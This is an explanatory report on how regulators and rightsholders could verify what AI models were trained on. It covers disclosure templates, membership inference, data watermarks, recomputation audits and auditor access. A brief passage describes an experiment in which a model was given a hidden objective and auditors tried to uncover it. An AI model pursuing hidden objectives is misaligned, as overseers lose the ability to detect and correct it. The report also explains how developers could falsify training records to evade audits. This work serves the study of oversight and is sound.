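They scored the five documents on 242 metrics, such as whether the developer had given its name and, separately, its contact details. Each document scored 1, 0.5 or 0 on each metric, weighted by the metric's importance. They grouped the results into "transparency", mainly whether the answers are clear and complete, and "usefulness", whether people can find and understand the document.

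| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

In one answer about public data, Microsoft wrote only that it follows the laws on personal information. It left out the later questions about where personal data came from.

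These scores measure how well a developer filled in the template. The assessors could not see the training data, so a developer that invented plausible answers might have earned an A. The assessors also left out questions that did not apply. Bria AI reported that it used only licensed data, about which the template asks very little, so it had few chances to lose marks. One person scored each summary and a second person reviewed those scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is a weaker test than having two people score separately.

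In a March essay, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that if small open-source teams can complete the form, wealthy companies can too. This is a good answer to complaints about cost, but it doesn't address secrecy, because a project that already publishes its data reveals no secrets by describing it.

By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained its powers, there were many more summaries. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 and graded 38 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The grades averaged about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

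The lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they used, so nobody could look up the pages. Mistral did not name its crawlers, which left website owners unable to block them. Google covered whole families of models with a single document. A regulator could find omissions like these without seeing any training data, and could demand corrections at once.

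The count had doubled by early December, when the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries. The lab had graded 64 of them. The page also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none, so 63% of the models or model families on its lists had one, compared with 66% in August. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the later list includes some old Microsoft models whose deadline is August 2027. The lab also describes its list of missing summaries as preliminary, and a variant of an existing model may not need its own summary.

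Fines and official letters probably had some effect. In August, the lab knew of only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent had also published summaries. The largest developers' summaries were still mediocre. No graded model from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI scored above C+ for transparency, and every graded model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got D+ for usefulness. The lab found an OpenAI summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The top grades went mostly to small open projects, such as those of the French company Pleias.

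Developers publish the summaries on their own websites and, as Maynard points out, nobody keeps an official list, so even counting them takes research. Maynard collected summaries independently and found that developers differed most clearly in the kinds of material they reported. Google, Meta and OpenAI reported images, audio and video, while the open projects in the collection reported only text. The reported size ranges were much less informative.

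### From a description to the data itself

Shen and colleagues arrange the possible disclosures by how close they bring an outsider to the data.

| Level | What the outsider gets | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the contents, size and processing | Do the data include personal information? |
| 1b. Supply chain information | An account of how the developer collected or licensed the data, and who labelled them | Did the developer pay for its news articles? |
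| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no about a particular item | Did the developer use this book? |
| 2b. Subset access | A sample or some other part of the data | Do the data represent the people who will use the model? |
| 2c. Full access | All the data | What else is in there? |

The EU summary and AB 2013 both stop at level 1, which is enough for some purposes. A hospital can learn from a description whether a model's developer used Polish text, for example. But the Commission lists many purposes for its template, including copyright, privacy, discrimination, scientific research and competition, and several of them require level 2. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch the specification gap.

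An accurate description of training data may not be enough for a regulator to judge whether a model discriminates. A developer may truthfully list sources from fifty countries even if 95% of the text comes from one, and an auditor would need a large random sample to notice. Regulators also can't reliably infer whether a model is fair from how representative its data is, because developers can give some examples more weight during training. Officials checking for discrimination may learn more by testing the model than by reading about its data.

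### One author and one book

A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book has a level 2a question. The EU summary might help her if it names a public dataset, because she could download the dataset and search for her title. The summary would not help her in this way if the dataset fell below the 3% threshold.

If the book came from a private collection, the developer has to name the collection only if the public already knows the developer used it. If the book's publisher licensed it, the summary shows that the developer has licensed some text but doesn't name the publisher. If a crawler copied the book from a pirate site, the site may be among the 90% of domains that the summary doesn't list. Even if the site is listed, that proves only that the developer used something from it.

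She could then write to the developer. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used protected content from a particular domain that is missing from the list. Answering is voluntary, and the answer may be about the website rather than her book. The AI Office checks whether developers have filled in the form properly, but it does not check for individual works such as hers.

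A disclosure under AB 2013 gives her even less information. If the developer answers that its datasets may include copyrighted material, that could refer to nearly any novel published in her lifetime, so she can't tell which ones were used.

Rightsholders get more specific answers by suing. Shen and colleagues mention a US case in which a court let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data. But a lawsuit is expensive, and the answers can still be doubtful. In a case against Meta, copyright owners pointed out that the company had identified only nine magazine issues, over a 17-year period, as training data for its AI. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

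A law could give the novelist a right to a yes-or-no answer about whether her book is in the training data. The law would have to define what counts as a match, because the data might contain a full copy, a translation or two pages quoted in a review. Someone would also have to check the answer, and it is a separate technical question whether tests on the finished model can do that.

### What happened with food labels

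Campaigners for these laws often compare them to nutrition labels, which became widespread in the United States after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a standard format in 1973. Shen and colleagues think the comparison is less encouraging than it sounds.

In 1994, the FDA tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. The law still required accurate labels, but companies had largely become responsible for checking their own.

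Competitors did some of the enforcing. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, accusing it of exaggerating the pomegranate content of a drink. Meanwhile, federal officials were investigating POM's own claims that pomegranate juice prevents disease. Rivals have a reason to look for false claims, but they tend to pursue the ones that cost them sales, which may not be the ones that harm the public most.

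Shen and colleagues use this history to illustrate an enforcement gap, where the law requires disclosure but nobody makes sure that it is complete and true. AI disclosures look harder to check in at least one respect. A chemist can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice without asking the manufacturer, but buying access to a model doesn't let anyone measure how much of its training data came from newspapers. However, there are far fewer leading AI models to check than food products.

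Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up for weak enforcement of AB 2013. To sue, an author would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose something. Showing that the developer used her book would not be enough. She could seek a court order or restitution, but not the civil penalty. Shen and colleagues expect most people in her position to sue over copyright or privacy instead.

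Labeling rules can also have bad effects when companies comply. After US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more labels listed it, because companies were less likely to get into trouble for declaring too much sesame than too little. A news report that Shen and colleagues cite found that sesame had ended up in more foods, so people with the allergy had fewer things to eat, though they had better warnings.

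An AI developer can protect itself in a similar way by stating that its data may include copyrighted works and personal information. The statement would be hard to prove false, and if every developer made it, customers who wanted to avoid models trained on such data would have no alternative. A regulator could discourage blanket statements by requiring a definite answer for each source, with a separate "not known" option that the developer would have to justify using.

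This is part of what Shen and colleagues call the impact gap, meaning that a disclosure can be accurate and still change nothing. Customers may not understand it or may have no alternative, and companies may reword their documents without changing what they collect. Shen and colleagues cite American home loans, where as many as 50 forms overwhelm borrowers and do little to stop predatory lending. They suggest writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities who can interpret them for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already interprets the EU summaries, and its grades give the AI Office an idea of where to look first.

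### Why developers hold back

Developers usually cite trade secrets when they withhold details. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law violated its right to free speech and was too vague. The day after suing, xAI posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

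A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and it remains in force. According to PPC Land, he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had written mostly in generalities and had not claimed that its own datasets were unusual. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that AI companies' datasets often overlap. But the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI's free speech argument would eventually succeed. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by the end of the month, according to Popular AI.

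Open Future argues that a complete EU summary would reveal no real secrets, because the leading developers all use the same web pages. This is plausible for most pre-training data, but less convincing for the smaller datasets that developers use afterwards to teach particular skills. Shen and colleagues note that outsiders know little about which data made DeepSeek's R1 model so good at mathematics and programming, although its weights are public. A rival might well pay for that information. The EU template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, which protects much of what a rival could use.

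Developers also have reason to hold back because an honest disclosure can be evidence against them. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, which is 60 times the Californian penalty for one violation. A developer that named a pirated library with thousands of books could lose far more than one that published a vague summary and paid the fine. US courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted works is fair use, and therefore legal without permission. If they decide that it usually is, disclosure will be less risky for developers but also less useful to authors.

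A government can largely protect trade secrets by taking the details in confidence, as the EU does with the technical file, but the developer still risks lawsuits. If the file shows that the developer used pirated books, officials may have to act on it, or a court may order its release. The law could forbid both, but then a novelist whose book was pirated would gain nothing from the disclosure.

Officials could instead keep the full list of works confidential and tell individual authors only whether their work is on it. A rival would learn very little from one such answer. But each "yes" could still lead to a lawsuit, so the developer would have as much reason as before to leave the work off the list.

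## Can anyone verify what a model was trained on?

If a developer tells the novelist that her book is not in its training data, she has no obvious way to check. A regulator that receives a list of datasets has a larger problem, because it needs to know whether the list is complete as well as true. Shen and colleagues separate these questions using two terms from statistics. A list has good precision if the developer used everything on it, and good recall if it leaves nothing out.

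Recall, or whether the list is complete, is harder to check. The novelist has a copy of her novel, so she knows what to look for, but someone checking recall would have to test for everything that isn't on the list, including private collections that nobody outside the company has heard of. Finding one undeclared book is enough to prove the list incomplete, but a checker who finds none after a thousand searches may still have missed some. Tax inspectors in Ecuador faced a similar problem with companies' costs.

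### How a membership test works

Membership inference uses a statistical test of a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given item was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a threat to privacy in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. One of their examples used hospital discharge records, where just knowing that someone's record is in the data reveals that the person was in hospital. Authors and publishers now hope to use the same tests as evidence that a model was trained on their work.

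For a language model, a typical test has four steps:

1. The tester gives the model a text and records how probable the model considered each token that actually came next. Training on a text usually raises these probabilities.
2. Some texts are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them, so the tester repeats the measurement on one or more reference models trained without the text. The difference between the results is the text's score.
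3. The tester scores other texts that the developer is known not to have used, and sets a threshold that only a few of them exceed, such as 1%. This is the false positive rate.
4. If the suspect text scores above the threshold, the tester flags it as training data.

A strong test takes a lot of computing power because of the reference models it needs. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Under normal training conditions, the result stayed below 0.7, and larger models were not consistently easier to test. Repetition made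 the test more accurate, with the result rising from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model was trained twice on half the text instead of once on all of it.

### Two correct accusations and ten false ones

Suppose a developer trained a model on 20 of a publisher's 1,000 books, and a test catches 10% of the books used and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test will flag about 2 of the 20 books used and about 10 of the other 980, so only about one in six flagged books was used in training. It will miss about 18 of the books used.

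If the developer had used 500 of the books, the same test would flag about 50 correctly and 5 wrongly. The publisher therefore can't tell how much to trust a flag without some idea of how many books the developer used, which is what it was trying to find out.

The best recent experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the test in this example is optimistic for most long texts. It used OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data and the order in which they were used. The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pre-training, replacing a small part of the original data with the chosen documents. For reference they used the institute's own model, which was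 trained on the same data without the substitutions and was a closer match than a real tester would ever have.

Training did leave a trace. Among documents that the model was trained on only once, the inserted document gained more in probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much that a test with a 1% false positive rate detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. On the 1,000 books, that test would find less than one of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 others. A refined version, which allowed for the noise in each document's score, detected 8.8%. No test without a reference model detected more than 1.6%.

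Some texts were much easier to detect. The test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic, when its threshold was set just for them. For scientific papers, the detection rate was about 6% if the model had been trained on the paper once, 41% after four repetitions and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated papers are each based on only about 100 pairs. A novel copied on dozens of websites should therefore be easier to detect than a poem that appeared on one.

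A publisher can also test many works together. In the same experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. When the reference was an earlier published version of the model, the test needed 87 pairs. A publisher with a large catalogue could supply that many if it also had similar works that the developer definitely had not used.

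That condition is strict. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had not been trained on with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The model had been trained on many other scientific papers, which made all such papers more predictable to it, and testing more papers would not have fixed this.

### What the model would have done without the book

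This is also the main reason *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) rejects ordinary membership tests as proof. An accuser has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a developer who hadn't used the book. This requires knowing how the model would have behaved if its developer had trained it on the same data without the book. Outsiders don't have the rest of the data, and could rarely afford to train the model if they did.

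Researchers have tried several substitutes. Some compare a newspaper's older articles with those it published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, and other researchers have shown that a simple program can often tell the two groups apart without using the model. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but if the developer last copied the newspaper's website a year earlier, neither group was in the training data.

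An author could also test whether a model was trained on a published text by comparing the probabilities it assigns to that text and to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with this test by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and was as likely to choose "Leo Osborne" as "Harry Potter". A model that was never trained on the novels would still assign the real name a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites about Harry Potter. Publishing the book changed the rest of the web, so the discarded name is no longer a fair comparison.

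The argument applies to tests on a finished commercial model. Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem by controlling the training themselves. A regulator could in principle order a developer to train a second model without the disputed book, but ordering the developer to open its data would be much cheaper.

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that a developer can also make these tests less reliable by rewording the text before training.

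### Planting a marker before publication

Authors can create a fair comparison group if they prepare before they publish. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news provider adds a randomly chosen nine-digit number to each article. Later, it compares the probability a model assigns to that number with the probabilities for the other numbers it could have chosen.

If the model never saw the number, nothing connects the model with the random choice, so the number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If there are N possible markers and the publisher makes an accusation only when the true one ranks among the top k, the chance of a false accusation is at most

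k/N

With 1,000 possible markers, counting a top-10 rank as a positive result gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the developer's data or methods, because the randomness comes from the publisher's own choice of marker.

For the proof to hold, the publisher has to pick the marker at random and should be able to show later that it chose it before seeing the model's answers. The marker also has to be too meaningless for anyone to quote. If it spread to other websites, the model could learn it without being trained on the original article.

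A test with a low risk of false accusations can still miss much of what a model was trained on. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, could reliably detect random-looking codes in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, if each code occurred at least 90 times. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid invented sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They could not detect medium-length sentences even after 100 repetitions, but they could detect longer sentences that were repeated often enough.

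Developers routinely delete duplicate text, which can remove markers that rely on repetition, so researchers have looked for markers that resemble ordinary writing. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes invented facts, which survive filtering better than repeated strings. With the method in *STAMP Your Content* (2025), an author prepares several rewordings of a text, each with a different hidden statistical pattern, and publishes only one. A model that consistently assigns the published version a higher probability than the others was probably trained on it. The method in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) sets a mathematical limit on false accusations and requires only sending the model questions, but its experiments cover fine-tuning (a form of post-training), not pre-training.

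These methods suit newspapers and others who publish continuously, but they don't help the novelist if her book is already out. They can only show that a developer used marked material, so a regulator could not use them to find out what else is in the data.

### When a model recites a text

Many people would find a recited page more convincing than a statistical score. Zhang and colleagues also accept long recitations as sound evidence that a model was trained on a text, because a model is very unlikely to produce several distinctive sentences of a novel by chance. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of some copyrighted books from commercial models, but most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A model's failure to recite a book is therefore poor evidence that it wasn't trained on that book.

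Recitation also leaves some doubt about whether the passage was in the model's training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training models from scratch. They collected passages of 50 tokens, about 40 words, that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model, which could still complete about 40% of the passages.

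Most of these passages had left traces in the data, such as near-copies with a few changed words or shorter fragments. Others were easy to guess, such as sequences of numbers. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, about 1% remained. They also showed that someone could deliberately build a dataset that leads a model to complete a text even though the dataset does not contain that text under the usual definitions.

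These results can help either side in a dispute. If a model reproduces one sentence from a book, its developer can reply that the model learned it from a quotation. An entire chapter is much harder to explain away, though it could still come from a copy on somebody's website rather than the collection the developer denies having. A developer's statement that a novel is not in its data may also be accurate under a narrow definition of a match, even though the model was trained on text that covers much of it.

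### Checking with the developer's help

A cooperative developer can offer much better evidence. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the developer give an auditor a complete record of the training run, which the auditor then checks by repeating parts of the run.

The method relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. Once the auditor has the code, the developer can't substitute another file without the auditor noticing. The code reveals nothing useful about the file's contents. It also doesn't prove that they are true, because a developer can commit to a false record.

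During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It also records which data the model read in each segment between checkpoints, and commits to both the checkpoints and the data records. The auditor then chooses some segments at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each using the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. If the developer used substantially different data from what it declared for that segment, the two will not match.

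A dishonest developer might try to fabricate an innocent-looking training record to fit a finished model. To make this harder, Choi and colleagues use a code computed from the dataset to set the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one character of the dataset, the required order changes completely, and the old checkpoints no longer fit.

The auditor does not have to repeat the whole run. If the developer falsified a share f of the segments and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

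1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are falsified, an auditor who checks 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. If 10% are falsified, 29 checks give the same chance. If only 0.1% are falsified, 300 checks give about a 26% chance, and the auditor would need roughly 3,000 to reach 95%.

These numbers do not depend on the length of the run, so dividing it into many short segments reduces the auditor's work. The 100-billion-parameter model in the section on computing power cost $12.5 million to train. If the developer divided that run into 10,000 equal segments, 300 checks would repeat 3% of it and cost about $375,000.

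Choi and colleagues also describe a test that covers every segment and takes less computation. A model's memorization is slightly stronger for recent training data than for older data, so each checkpoint should show the strongest memorization of the data declared for the segment just before it. Running this and the related checks on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The auditor can then repeat the training for segments that look suspicious.

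The formula holds only if the developer can't predict which segments the auditor will choose, and if a false segment always fails when the auditor recomputes it. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) meets the first condition by choosing segments with random numbers generated only after the developer has committed. The paper's measurements roughly matched the formula. It also found that statistical tests could not distinguish a fabricated run from an honest one if the fabricator had copied the statistics of genuine training, so only recomputation caught it. But the largest models tested had 500,000 parameters, and a 100-billion-parameter model is 200,000 times bigger.

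### What recomputation can miss

Recomputation is good at catching a developer that misdescribes much of its data, but it would probably miss a single added book. If the 100-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 10,000 segments, each segment has 1.5 billion tokens. A novel of 130,000 tokens is less than 0.01% of one segment. An auditor who checks 300 segments has a 3% chance of choosing the one that contains the novel, and might see no difference even then. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

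Two honest repetitions of the same training do not give exactly the same weights, because chips that work in parallel round numbers in slightly different ways and the small errors build up. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult in training systems optimised for speed. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small mismatches, which leaves some room for cheating. Other researchers found ways to fake the records in an earlier version of this approach. Choi and colleagues' defences caught all the published attacks the team considered, but the team has no mathematical proof that nobody will find another that works.

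The method also works less well for reinforcement learning. The model produces its own answers during training and learns from the rewards they receive, so the developer cannot commit to the data in advance. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training, so the strongest form of the check does not cover an important part of a modern model's training.

A more basic problem is that the auditor checks only the training run the developer has declared. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an auditor must establish that the declared work produces the claimed result, and that nobody could feasibly have produced the record without doing that work. A developer could satisfy both conditions and still have trained another model in secret.

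Auditors have a few ways to look for a hidden run:

- They can compute a code from the weights that customers are using and compare it with the code from the end of the declared run. This shows whether the developer has audited one model and sold another.
- *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a piece of the weights they are working on. The developer would have to provide a training record that explains each piece.
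- Repeating the declared work shows how much computing it needs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites research in which this greatly narrowed the estimate of how much hidden computing a site's electricity use could conceal.

These checks would miss undeclared material that reaches a model through distillation. A developer could train one model on pirated novels and a second only on stories written by the first. The second model's training record would be accurate and complete without listing the novels, so an auditor would have to ask for the first model's record too.

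The developer must also trust the auditor with its data, weights and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that an auditor can check practically every property of a declared run by repeating part of it, but it assumes a data centre that both sides trust. Such trust is difficult to establish between rival governments but should be easier between a company and its regulator, which may already have the legal right to see the material. The regulator would still need suitable chips.

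### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof could, in theory, remove the need for that trust. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could prove that it produced certain weights by training on the dataset it committed to, while keeping both secret.

The obstacle is computing time, because the proof has to cover every calculation in the training run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. The modest language model in Choi and colleagues' main experiment took 18,000 steps to train. At that rate, which is optimistic for a language model, the proof would take about six months.

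Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer commit to a finished model and then prove how it performs on test material that the auditor chooses after the commitment. The proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters. Because it does not cover training, it gives no direct evidence about the data. It could show that a developer had honestly run a membership test on its real weights, but the test would still have the high error rates described above.

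Even if a proof of training took little compute, it would only connect a model with a dataset. The developer would have to prove separately whether the dataset contained a pirated novel, and the proof of training would not reveal a second training run.

### Opening the dataset

Inspecting a dataset is the most direct way to find out what it contains, and public datasets show how much this can reveal. LAION-5B, which a German non-profit released in 2022, contains links to 5.85 billion images with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

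In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B had 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Thiel used the dataset's own safety scores to select likely entries, then compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so nobody had to look through billions of pictures. Child protection specialists confirmed many of the matches. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. In 2024, Human Rights Watch examined less than 0.0001% of the entries and found 170 photos of Brazilian children.

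Both audits found images that the dataset's creators had missed, but neither could establish how many there were, because fingerprints only match pictures that someone has already catalogued and some of the links no longer worked. The audits also came after developers had trained models on the data. Still, outsiders were able to audit this dataset, which they cannot do with the private datasets behind most leading models.

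Searching text is also practical at large scale. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues needed to confirm that OLMo had not been trained on their test documents. They searched all 8.3 tebibytes of its published training data for any shared passage of at least 40 words, and removed 156 documents that overlapped. A regulator with similar access could answer the novelist's question this way, though it might miss a translation or a heavily reworded version.

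### What copyright owners obtained in court

American courts can force a company to open its data during a lawsuit. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company that their representatives could examine training data at its office, on a secured computer without internet access. The representatives could not bring phones or cameras into the room.

In a separate case, experts for *The New York Times* and another publisher spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data in November 2024. OpenAI engineers then accidentally erased some of the results. The company recovered many of the files but not their original names and folders, and the publishers said that without these the files couldn't show where their articles had been used. OpenAI disputed the publishers' account of who was responsible. The experts had depended on OpenAI, the company they were inspecting, to keep their work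 safe.

Authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and records showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online libraries. In June 2025, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each, in the largest known settlement. Ertan and colleagues point out that the ruling relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of how the model behaved.

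The settlement produced a list in which authors could look up their books, which gave many novelists a definite answer. But the list covered what Anthropic had downloaded, not what each model was trained on, and it left out books without a timely copyright registration. It was not presented as a complete account of the training data. Download records can still help investigators check whether a developer's disclosure is complete, because they can reveal a collection the developer never mentioned.

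### What a regulator could do, and what it needs developers to keep

With access to a model's weights, the AI Office could run membership tests with more information than an author would have, but in most cases it would still lack a fair comparison group. These tests could help it decide where to look, especially with large collections, but a fine based on a single flagged book would be hard to defend.

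The AI Office would learn more by asking for the dataset, or for a supervised search of it, along with purchase and download records. It could then use recomputation to check that the developer had shown it the real dataset. It is unclear whether the Commission's power to demand information extends to a full copy of the training data, and a company might well challenge such a demand in court.

All of this fails if the developer has deleted the data. Neither the EU's technical file nor the Code of Practice's ten-year commitment covers the data themselves, so a developer could keep a perfect file and still delete the dataset as soon as training ended.

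Authors suing OpenAI have already encountered this problem. They learned during the lawsuit that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books in 2022, after using them to train GPT-3. OpenAI said it deleted the books because it no longer used them, while the authors suspected they were pirated. In November 2025, a judge ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the decision. Those messages may explain the deletion, but they are much less useful than the books themselves for verifying what the model was trained on.

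Storage cost is a weak reason to delete training text. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large disks. Images and video need far more space. Checkpoints are also expensive to keep. One checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model, including the extra information needed to resume training, can exceed a terabyte, so 10,000 of them could take up more than 10,000 terabytes.

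Nguyen and colleagues reduce this burden by choosing segments during training. The developer keeps the chosen checkpoints and deletes the others. A regulator could do the same, but it would need to know about the run before the run ended and have rules requiring the developer to make commitments from the start. If the regulator waited until someone complained about the finished model, most of the checkpoints would be gone.

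Developers sometimes have good reasons to delete data. Privacy law may require them to erase a person's information, and the Anthropic settlement required the company to destroy its pirated files. A commitment could survive the deletion, and an auditor could use it to check whether a copy from elsewhere was identical to the deleted data. This would work for a public dataset that others had kept, but it would rarely help the novelist. Her own file would almost certainly differ from the developer's by at least one character, so the codes would not match.

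Lawmakers could let an independent custodian keep a sealed copy of the training data for audits alone, or allow deletion only after an auditor had searched the data and recorded the results. They could also make unjustified deletion an offence in itself. When a business has lost its books, tax authorities can often estimate its income and leave the business to prove the estimate wrong. An AI regulator could similarly presume that a developer had trained a model on a disputed collection if the developer had obtained the collection, trained the model soon afterwards and kept no record of the data used.

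## Do public bodies have the access and staff to audit AI systems?

A regulator with a developer's dataset, weights and logs still needs people who can examine them. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to the inside of models since August 2026, but only a few dozen people work in the unit that would use that power. Britain's AI Security Institute employs far more specialists, but no law requires developers to give them access.

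### What an auditor can establish with each kind of access

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards. It distinguishes auditability from explainability. An auditor can check a model that nobody fully understands if the developer has kept the data, logs and documents an outsider needs.

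An auditor with black-box access, the lowest level, can only send the model questions and read its answers. This is enough to prove that a failure exists, because one set of working instructions for a nerve agent shows that the model can produce them. It is much harder to prove that a failure doesn't exist. As with spot checks on a training run, after n random tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

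A chatbot that gives no bad answers in 3,000 tests could still give bad answers to close to 0.1% of questions. If it answers 100 million questions a day, that would be about 100,000 bad answers. The 0.1% upper limit holds only if the test questions resemble the ones people ask.

Outsiders can learn more when they can compare a system's outputs with what happened later. Verma and colleagues mention the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica's journalists compared the scores of thousands of people in Florida with their later arrest records, without seeing the formula. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The vendor replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance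 of rearrest for both groups, which was also largely true. Mathematicians later showed that a system generally can't be fair in both senses when the groups have different rearrest rates, and the law had not specified which standard the program should meet.

An auditor with somewhat more access, often called grey-box access, may see the model's written reasoning, the probabilities behind its answers, or a version without the usual filters. This can show whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter the company could remove.

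With white-box access, which includes the weights, an auditor can train the model a little further to see whether it has an ability it was not showing, or use its internal calculations to search automatically for questions that make it fail. In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask questions failed. Only one team failed, and the successful teams also benefited from the training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the weights.

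Auditors can use documents, code, usage data and interviews to find out things that no test of the model can show, such as whether the company tested the version it sells and how many tests it ran before reporting the good ones. But developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, according to Verma and colleagues. Interviews can fill some gaps, though engineers may misremember or protect their employer, so an auditor would still want a log or message that supports what they say.

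| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | That a failure exists, and roughly how common it is | Whether other questions cause failures |
| Reasoning, probabilities or unfiltered versions | Whether a filter is responsible for good behaviour | Abilities the model does not show |
| Weights | Whether further training reveals a hidden ability | What many of the internal signals mean |
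| Documents, code, usage data and staff | What the company tested, changed and knew | Anything nobody recorded or will admit |

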